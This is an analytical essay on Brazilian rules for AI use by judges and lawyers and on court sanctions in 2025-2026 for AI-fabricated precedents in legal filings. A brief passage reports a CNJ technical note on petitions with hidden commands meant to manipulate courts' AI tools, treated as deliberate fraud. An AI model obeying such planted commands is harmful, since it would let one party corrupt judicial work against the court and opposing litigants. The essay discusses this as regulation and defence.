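Article 19 says that a judge "may" mention the use of generative AI in the body of a ruling, and article 33 repeats that this is up to whoever signs it. But the court's internal system must automatically record the use, for statistics, monitoring and possible audit. Judges who subscribe privately to AI tools must also report their use to the court, as must managers whose staff use such tools. This matters because a court's system can't automatically record the use of a personal ChatGPT account.

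### The two texts side by side

| | Resolution 615/2025 | Recommendation 001/2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it addresses | Judges and court staff, except at the Supreme Court | Lawyers |
| Legal force | Binding | Advisory |
| Checking | The judge verifies and reviews the output | The lawyer reviews all output in full and gives the court only verified information |
| Confidentiality | No sealed material in private tools without anonymisation or effective safeguards | Protect professional secrecy and avoid details that identify the client |
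| Disclosure | Optional in the ruling, compulsory inside the court | Written notice to the client and signed consent; no notice to the court or opponent |
| Training | Compulsory for private use; courts must offer it | Lawyers keep up to date and firms train their teams |
| Oversight | A national committee monitors use and courts report incidents | Partners and managers supervise their own firms |
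| Penalties | None in the text; courts and the CNJ apply the general rules on judicial discipline | None in the text; the Bar applies the Statute and Code of Ethics |

The CNJ resolution has more legal force than the Bar's recommendation, but the difference is smaller than it looks. CNJ resolutions are administrative acts, although Ramos argues in *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial* that they also shape how judges reason. Under Article 40, the national committee monitors breaches "without disciplinary character". It can refer a problem to the competent body, which for a judge is normally the judge's own court, though the CNJ can also act. A judge who issues an unchecked chatbot draft as a ruling therefore faces no automatic penalty under the resolution, much like a lawyer who ignores the recommendation.

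The judges' rules provide clearly stronger oversight than the Bar's recommendation. Courts must tell the committee within 72 hours of identifying an "adverse event", which includes an incident that harms the provision of services. A ruling based on invented precedents seems to fit this definition, though the resolution does not mention that example. The Bar has no equivalent register of errors by lawyers.

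### Client consent and the judge's silence

Neither the Bar's recommendation nor the 2025 rules for judges require lawyers or judges to disclose AI use in their filings or decisions. The Bar recommends, but does not require, that lawyers have the client sign a notice before they use a chatbot for legal research, and this notice goes only to the client. Judges must keep an internal record of their AI use, but they don't have to tell the parties that a chatbot helped with a decision.

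Foreign guidelines draw a similar distinction between judges and lawyers. Maranhão's comparison found that courts in the United Kingdom and New Zealand did not require judges to disclose AI use, while lawyers' associations in California and Europe recommended that lawyers tell their clients about it. UNESCO recommended in draft guidelines that judges also disclose AI use when a text could affect the parties' rights.

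There are good reasons for treating lawyers and judges differently. Clients choose and pay their lawyers and trust them with secrets, so they have an interest in how their lawyers work. Litigants don't hire the judge and can't be given a veto over the judge's tools. Under the British guidance, judges are personally responsible for what they sign and generally don't have to describe their research or preparatory work. Judges do have to give reasons, which the losing side can challenge on appeal no matter who drafted them. Requiring judges to disclose their use of AI might also lead to appeals about the software even when the reasoning is sound.

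The argument against rests on the judge's power. If a lawyer invents a precedent, the opponent and the judge can both catch it before it does harm. An invented precedent in a judgment already carries the state's authority, and the losing party may have to pay for an appeal to remove it. In the Acre case, the defeated lawyer found the error. The internal record is of little help to such a lawyer, because the resolution does not expressly entitle a party to see the entry for its own case. This is also hard to reconcile with article 1, which says litigants should be aware of AI use "when applicable".

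The second argument seems stronger for rulings in which AI did substantial drafting, but it supports notifying the parties, not requiring their consent. Giving the parties access to the record on request would let them examine a doubtful citation more closely without giving them control over the judge. The citations would still need checking, because a declaration that a judge used ChatGPT does not show whether the precedents exist.

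### The Bar's role in the judges' rules

The Bar's rapporteur asked in the vote for the recommendation to be sent to the CNJ, whose working group approved its own text a month later. The recommendation's influence on that text is doubtful, since the resolution's preamble credits the working group and a public hearing in September 2024 but does not mention the recommendation.

The resolution gives the Bar two representatives on the new National Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the Judiciary, probably one full member and one alternate. They may speak but not vote. The same limit applies to prosecutors, public defenders and civil society, which leaves the votes with judges and the CNJ's councillors and staff. The committee can restrict the private tools that judges use, and the Bar can argue for tighter limits but can't block a decision. The Bar also has access to audit and monitoring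 reports on the courts' systems. If there are signs that a system violates fundamental rights, the Bar can see the impact assessments and petition the committee to consider an audit.

These rules create no duty for lawyers. The resolution covers AI "within the judiciary" and mentions lawyers as external users, meaning people who interact with the courts' own systems. A lawyer who drafts a petition with ChatGPT outside those systems is not an external user. A judge could still cite the resolution to show what careful use of AI looks like, but would have to base any penalty on the Code of Civil Procedure.

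It is unclear whether courts have cited it when sanctioning lawyers. A document from the Federal District's court of justice (TJDFT) quotes its transparency rule, but alongside comments on the STJ's own AI tool and how judges use AI, so the document is weak evidence that the rule has spread to lawyers' filings.

The CNJ came closer to the subject on 9 June 2026, when it approved a technical note on petitions with hidden commands meant to manipulate a court's AI. The reporting councillor was Rodrigo Badaró, apparently the lawyer who had proposed the Bar's guidelines two years earlier. A CNJ bulletin (2026) summarises the note, which follows Resolution 615 on matters such as training and human supervision. Under the note, courts that find a hidden command should record it in the case file. The note sets no penalty for the lawyer and leaves any sanction to the judge and the court concerned.

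## Sanctions for invented precedents in 2025 and 2026

While the Bar and the CNJ were writing their rules, judges in local trial courts and the Supreme Court were already finding fabricated citations in lawyers' filings. The judges agree that a lawyer must check a precedent before citing it, but disagree about who should be penalized when the lawyer doesn't and whether carelessness alone is bad faith.

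### The number of cases and the range of fines

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps an international list of court decisions on material invented by AI. His *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 worldwide by 17 May 2026. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), a short notice about the list, gives a total of 1,545 for 4 June, an increase of five a day, though some additions may be older decisions. Neither total shows Brazil's share.

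A count of the Brazilian cases in Charlotin's list would be a poor measure of how often lawyers file invented rulings. With a few exceptions, he includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The list therefore leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge noticed but did not mention. Charlotin invites readers to send him cases, so decisions that reached the press are probably overrepresented. He also includes people who represented themselves, so the number of cases is not the number of lawyers caught.

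According to Charlotin, the electoral court imposed its 2023 fine of R$2,604, exactly two minimum wages, on 14 April in the suit against Bolsonaro. He classifies the problem as a fabricated submission and records no invented case law.

*Uso ético da IA pelo advogado na prática jurídica*, by Ana Amelia Menna Barreto, reports dozens of cases in Brazil alone by October 2025. Menna Barreto chairs the AI commission of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers (IAB), a jurists' association separate from the Bar. The cases come from 13 courts, including the STF, the STJ and a local civil court in Caucaia, Ceará. Judges found invented rulings, imaginary judges, decisions falsely attributed to real justices, and altered versions of binding precedents.

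The penalties she lists are fines of 2% to 10% of the adjusted value of the case, a fine of twenty minimum wages (about R$30,000 in 2025) and an order to pay double the initial court costs.

Some of these penalties are hard to reconcile with the Code of Civil Procedure. The bad-faith fine must stay below 10%, and twenty minimum wages is double the limit for a case of trivial value. Courts may have reached these figures by adding two fines, but Menna Barreto does not give the calculations. She also reports that judges fined lawyers for acts against the dignity of justice, although article 77, paragraph 6, exempts lawyers from that fine.

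It is unclear whether any Brazilian court punished a lawyer for a fabricated citation in 2023 or 2024, because Menna Barreto does not date her cases and OAB-RJ's list of punished lawyers starts in 2025. In April 2025, the state court of Paraná rejected an appeal with 43 invented rulings, according to *TJ/PR rejeita recurso feito por IA que inventou 43 jurisprudências* (2025), the blog vitimasfalsoscondominios's repost of a report by the legal news site Migalhas. The reporting judge stressed that lawyers have to check anything they draft with AI.

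### The watermark in the Supreme Court

Two months later the Supreme Court considered Reclamação 78.890, a complaint from Bahia that an authority had disobeyed the Court. The lawyer named three decisions the authority had supposedly violated. According to the IAB's *Inteligência Artificial e Advocacia* (2025), Justice Cristiano Zanin noticed that the petition cited non-existent rulings and misdescribed real ones. The petition made false statements about a binding precedent and one of the Court's own judgments.

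The pages also had the watermark "Created with MobiOffice". From these three signs, Zanin concluded that the lawyer had "possibly" used an AI tool and filed the text recklessly, without any review. He held that this was procedural bad faith.

The watermark is the weakest of the signs. MobiOffice is an office suite, so its name on a page shows which software someone used but is little evidence of who or what wrote the text. The false citations support the finding, and would do so even if the lawyer had copied them from a colleague. They were also central to the claim, because a complaint that someone disobeyed a ruling fails if the ruling does not exist. The IAB article does not give the penalty.

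### The prisoner's petition at the STJ

Justice Rogerio Schietti of the STJ went further than Zanin is reported to have gone by asking the lawyer for an explanation. The case was a habeas corpus petition for a man in pre-trial detention in Ituiutaba, Minas Gerais, on suspicion of drug trafficking. Correio da Manhã's *STJ identifica citações falsas de IA em habeas corpus* (2026) reports that all 16 of the petition's citations were faulty in some way. Some named the wrong reporting justice or panel, and others included quotations that did not appear in the decision.

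The lawyer replied that he had made "occasional" use of AI and had reviewed the material before filing it. Schietti did not believe he had reviewed it. The petition rested almost entirely on precedents from the higher courts, with no legal argument of the lawyer's own and no link between the rulings and the facts of the case. The 16 citations also contained 16 faults, which makes the claimed review hard to believe.

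Schietti could have rejected the petition outright, but he examined its merits because the client was in custody. He found that the lower court had given adequate reasons for the detention and refused interim release. He then wrote to the Bar. Correio da Manhã mentions no fine, and one would have been hard to calculate because habeas corpus has no court costs and no assigned value on which to base a percentage.

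Schietti wrote that using AI in legal practice is not wrong in itself, but in his view lawyers must still check what they sign. He ruled on whether the prisoner's detention was lawful and separately referred the lawyer's conduct to the Bar.

### Two labour courts and two different payers

In the summer of 2026, two regional labour courts reached opposite decisions on who should pay. In Sergipe, the court's 1st Panel fined a company whose lawyer had used AI and invented precedents, as Souto reported on 6 August in *TRT multa empresa após advogada usar IA e inventar precedentes judiciais* (2026). The Sergipe court had appeared in Menna Barreto's list the year before, so this was not its first such case.

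A month earlier, the 1st Panel of the Mato Grosso labour court had moved a fine in the other direction, from client to lawyer. MidiaNews' *TRT-MT multa advogado por usar precedentes falsos gerados por IA* (2026) reports that a worker in Cuiabá had asked the court to treat her contract as ended through her employer's fault. Her lawyer's initial petition cited five non-existent rulings, attributed to the Superior Labour Court and regional courts. The trial judge noticed and fined the worker 2% of the value of the case. He refused to write to the Bar, saying the company could do so itself.

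The company appealed, asking the panel to raise the fine to 10% and report the worker's lawyer. The panel agreed to the report but moved the fine from the worker to the lawyer.

Paulo Barrionuevo, the reporting judge, reasoned that a fine for bad faith is a punishment as well as compensation, so it should fall on the person who misbehaved. Building the legal argument and checking that precedents are genuine are reserved for lawyers. The worker had no legal training and could not have recognised a fake ruling, yet presuming that she took part would attribute to her an intent to deceive. Barrionuevo thought this would breach the principles that punishment requires personal fault, must be proportionate and may not pass from one person to another.

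### Who paid

| Who paid | Court and date | Problem in the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Labour court of Sergipe, reported August 2026 | Precedents invented with AI |
| Client at first, then the lawyer | Labour courts of Mato Grosso, July 2026 on appeal | Five non-existent rulings |
| No fine reported | STJ, May 2026 | Faults in all 16 cited rulings |
| No fine reported | State court of Tocantins, June 2026 | A false version of a binding STJ precedent |
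| No fine | 39th Labour Court of São Paulo, February 2026 | Unreviewed AI text, without invented rulings |

Menna Barreto says that courts have penalized clients as well as lawyers, but she does not identify a decision that made both pay for the same false citation. Joint liability does occur in other bad-faith cases. According to the STF's *RCL 92119 / AM* (2026), the Manacapuru lawyer whose fines Toffoli annulled had asked the Court to free lawyers from joint liability for them.

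The São Paulo case shows how much a client can lose even when there is no fine. In *ATSum 1001612-80.2025.5.02.0039*, before the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 2ª Região, a worker claimed R$10,300 from two companies. Her petition gave two sets of employment dates, two jobs, and three incompatible accounts of her severance fund: that the employer had paid nothing in, that the money was being withheld, and that the employer still owed her the difference.

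In the next filing, her lawyer attacked the first company for denying that it had employed her, but the company had admitted the employment, the period and the job. It told the judge that the lawyer had filed AI text without reading it. Judge Samuel Batista de Sá suspended the technical inspection of the workplace, asked for an explanation and found the answer unconvincing.

Batista de Sá dismissed the suit without deciding the merits. The worker became liable for the companies' legal fees, 10% of the value of the case, but he suspended payment because she had legal aid. A claimant can generally sue again after such a dismissal, but she will have lost months. Schietti protected the prisoner from a bad petition by considering the merits despite its flaws. Batista de Sá had less room to do the same because he could not tell which job and dates the worker was suing over.

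### Whether carelessness is bad faith

In June 2026, a lawyer in Tocantins argued, in effect, that good faith is presumed and bad faith has to be proved, a maxim Brazilian lawyers often invoke. A state appeal judge, Adolfo Amaro Mendes, had asked the Bar to investigate him over an appeal he filed for an over-indebted client who wanted to limit the loan payments his bank took from his salary. The appeal cited "Súmula 1085" of the STJ, which supposedly made deductions above 35% of net pay abusive. No such *súmula* (a numbered summary of settled case law) exists. The STJ does have a binding thesis numbered 1085, but, contrary to the appeal, it allows a bank to deduct payments from a current account if the customer authorised them in advance.

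Mendes wrote that the appeal had "deliberately altered" the thesis. In a statement printed in RedeTV!'s *Julgador aponta uso de inteligência artificial e pede punição a advogado* (2026), the lawyer denied using AI and said he had only mixed up the labels, writing "súmula 1085" for "theme 185". He added that judges often issue decisions that are contradictory or unrelated to the case, and that lawyers do not presume malice. He promised to appeal and to file a complaint against Mendes.

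His point about presuming malice is fair, and Mendes's reasoning partly supports it. The judge also blamed the lawyer for using AI without checking the result, and someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer unread has not deliberately altered anything. But the lawyer's account explains the wrong label better than it explains a text that reverses the real thesis.

Batista de Sá called the lawyer's failings evident but refused to report her to the Bar because he saw no sign of specific intent or of fraud reaching beyond the lawsuit. The company was free to file its own complaint with the Bar. His ruling gives only limited support to the intent requirement, because he did not decide whether to impose a bad-faith fine and he weighed her carelessness heavily against the claim.

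Zanin, by contrast, found bad faith without finding that the Bahia lawyer knew the rulings were false. He reasoned that filing them without review was reckless, and the Code lists reckless conduct as a form of bad faith. Barrionuevo took a similar position, although he insisted on personal fault. He thought AI had "probably" produced the false rulings and that they had been copied without any checking, which was enough for him to fine the lawyer. He did not fine the worker, because checking had never been her job.

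A technical note by CIJMG (2026), the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais courts, classifies citing invented case law as negligence, because lawyers have a duty to verify what they tell the court. Courts treat hiding text in filings to mislead AI tools as a separate matter of deliberate fraud. The Estado de Minas column *Quando a inteligência artificial erra, quem responde é o advogado* (2026) also holds lawyers responsible for non-existent precedents and for failing to check them, whatever tool produced them.

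Recklessness seems the better test. It follows the wording of the Code, and a judge can apply it without proof of what the lawyer was thinking. If the fault lies in filing a ruling without checking it, the court also doesn't have to decide whether AI produced the text. Zanin wrote that AI was "possibly" the source and Barrionuevo that it "probably" was, while the Tocantins lawyer denied using AI at all.

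The test still has to allow for honest mistakes. The CIJMG's term, negligence, covers slips that the Code's term, recklessness, does not. A lawyer who cites twenty real rulings and gets one case number wrong has been careless but hardly reckless. It is hard to defend forty-three invented rulings, or 16 faulty citations out of 16, as honest mistakes. In cases between those extremes, a request for explanation is useful because it lets the lawyer produce the real decision, withdraw the citation, or aggravate the misconduct by claiming a review that plainly never happened.

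The IAB's article goes further and suggests that indiscriminate use of AI may amount to *patrocínio infiel*, the crime of betraying a client's interests. That is unconvincing for most of these cases, because the crime requires intent and a lawyer who trusted a chatbot was usually trying to win the case.

### Whether the client should pay

Barrionuevo's argument for sparing the client is strong where blame is concerned. A worker who hires a lawyer cannot search the case law herself and may not know that the lawyer uses AI, as Menna Barreto points out.

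The bad-faith fine goes to the opponent, who may have spent hours looking for five rulings that do not exist. If the court fines nobody, the opponent gets nothing for that time unless the judge orders compensation separately. The client also chooses the lawyer and benefits when the lawyer's arguments succeed, so it is not absurd for the client to carry some of the risk.

The usual answer is that the client can pay the fine and then sue the lawyer. Menna Barreto notes that a lawyer may be liable to the client if the lawyer's misuse of AI causes the client to lose a claim or be fined. This remedy is nearly worthless for small sums. In a labour claim worth R$50,000, a 2% fine is R$1,000, and few workers would start a second lawsuit to recover it. A company such as the one in Sergipe can more easily question its lawyer, negotiate a refund or sue, and may have legal staff who could have caught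 the error. A court that fines clients could reasonably treat workers and companies differently.

Fining the lawyer directly is the fairest result, but it may not be lawful. Barrionuevo relied on the bad-faith fine in article 793-C of the labour code. Like article 79 of the Code of Civil Procedure, that article covers litigants and does not mention their lawyers. Toffoli had annulled the Manacapuru fines on similar grounds three months before the Mato Grosso decision. His ruling did not bind Barrionuevo's panel, because it decided only the Manacapuru case and concerned the Code of Civil Procedure, but the lawyer in Cuiabá could raise the same objection.

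If Toffoli is right, a court that accepts Barrionuevo's view of blame should, to be consistent, fine neither the lawyer nor the client, order the client's side to cover only the opponent's proven costs, and report the lawyer to the Bar.

### What happened after judges wrote to the Bar

None of the accounts of these cases reports a disciplinary decision. Menna Barreto, who also sits on the Federal Council's AI commission, wrote that judges had notified several state sections, but did not report the outcomes. The Mato Grosso section was due to look into the conduct of the lawyer in Cuiabá. According to RedeTV!, the Tocantins section asked the court for a copy of the ruling "for legal analysis" and pointed to the Bar's training courses on AI.

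The Bar may have acted despite the silence. Several of the referrals date from mid-2026, and a disciplinary case can take years. The Statute of the Legal Profession also keeps disciplinary proceedings confidential until they end. Even then, it forbids the Bar to publicise a censure, which is the likely penalty for a first fabricated citation.

This confidentiality weakens the case for leaving punishment to the Bar alone, because a censure warns only the lawyer who receives it, while other lawyers can read a court decision that imposes a fine. The Bar could publish the number of complaints about fabricated citations and their outcomes without naming anyone.
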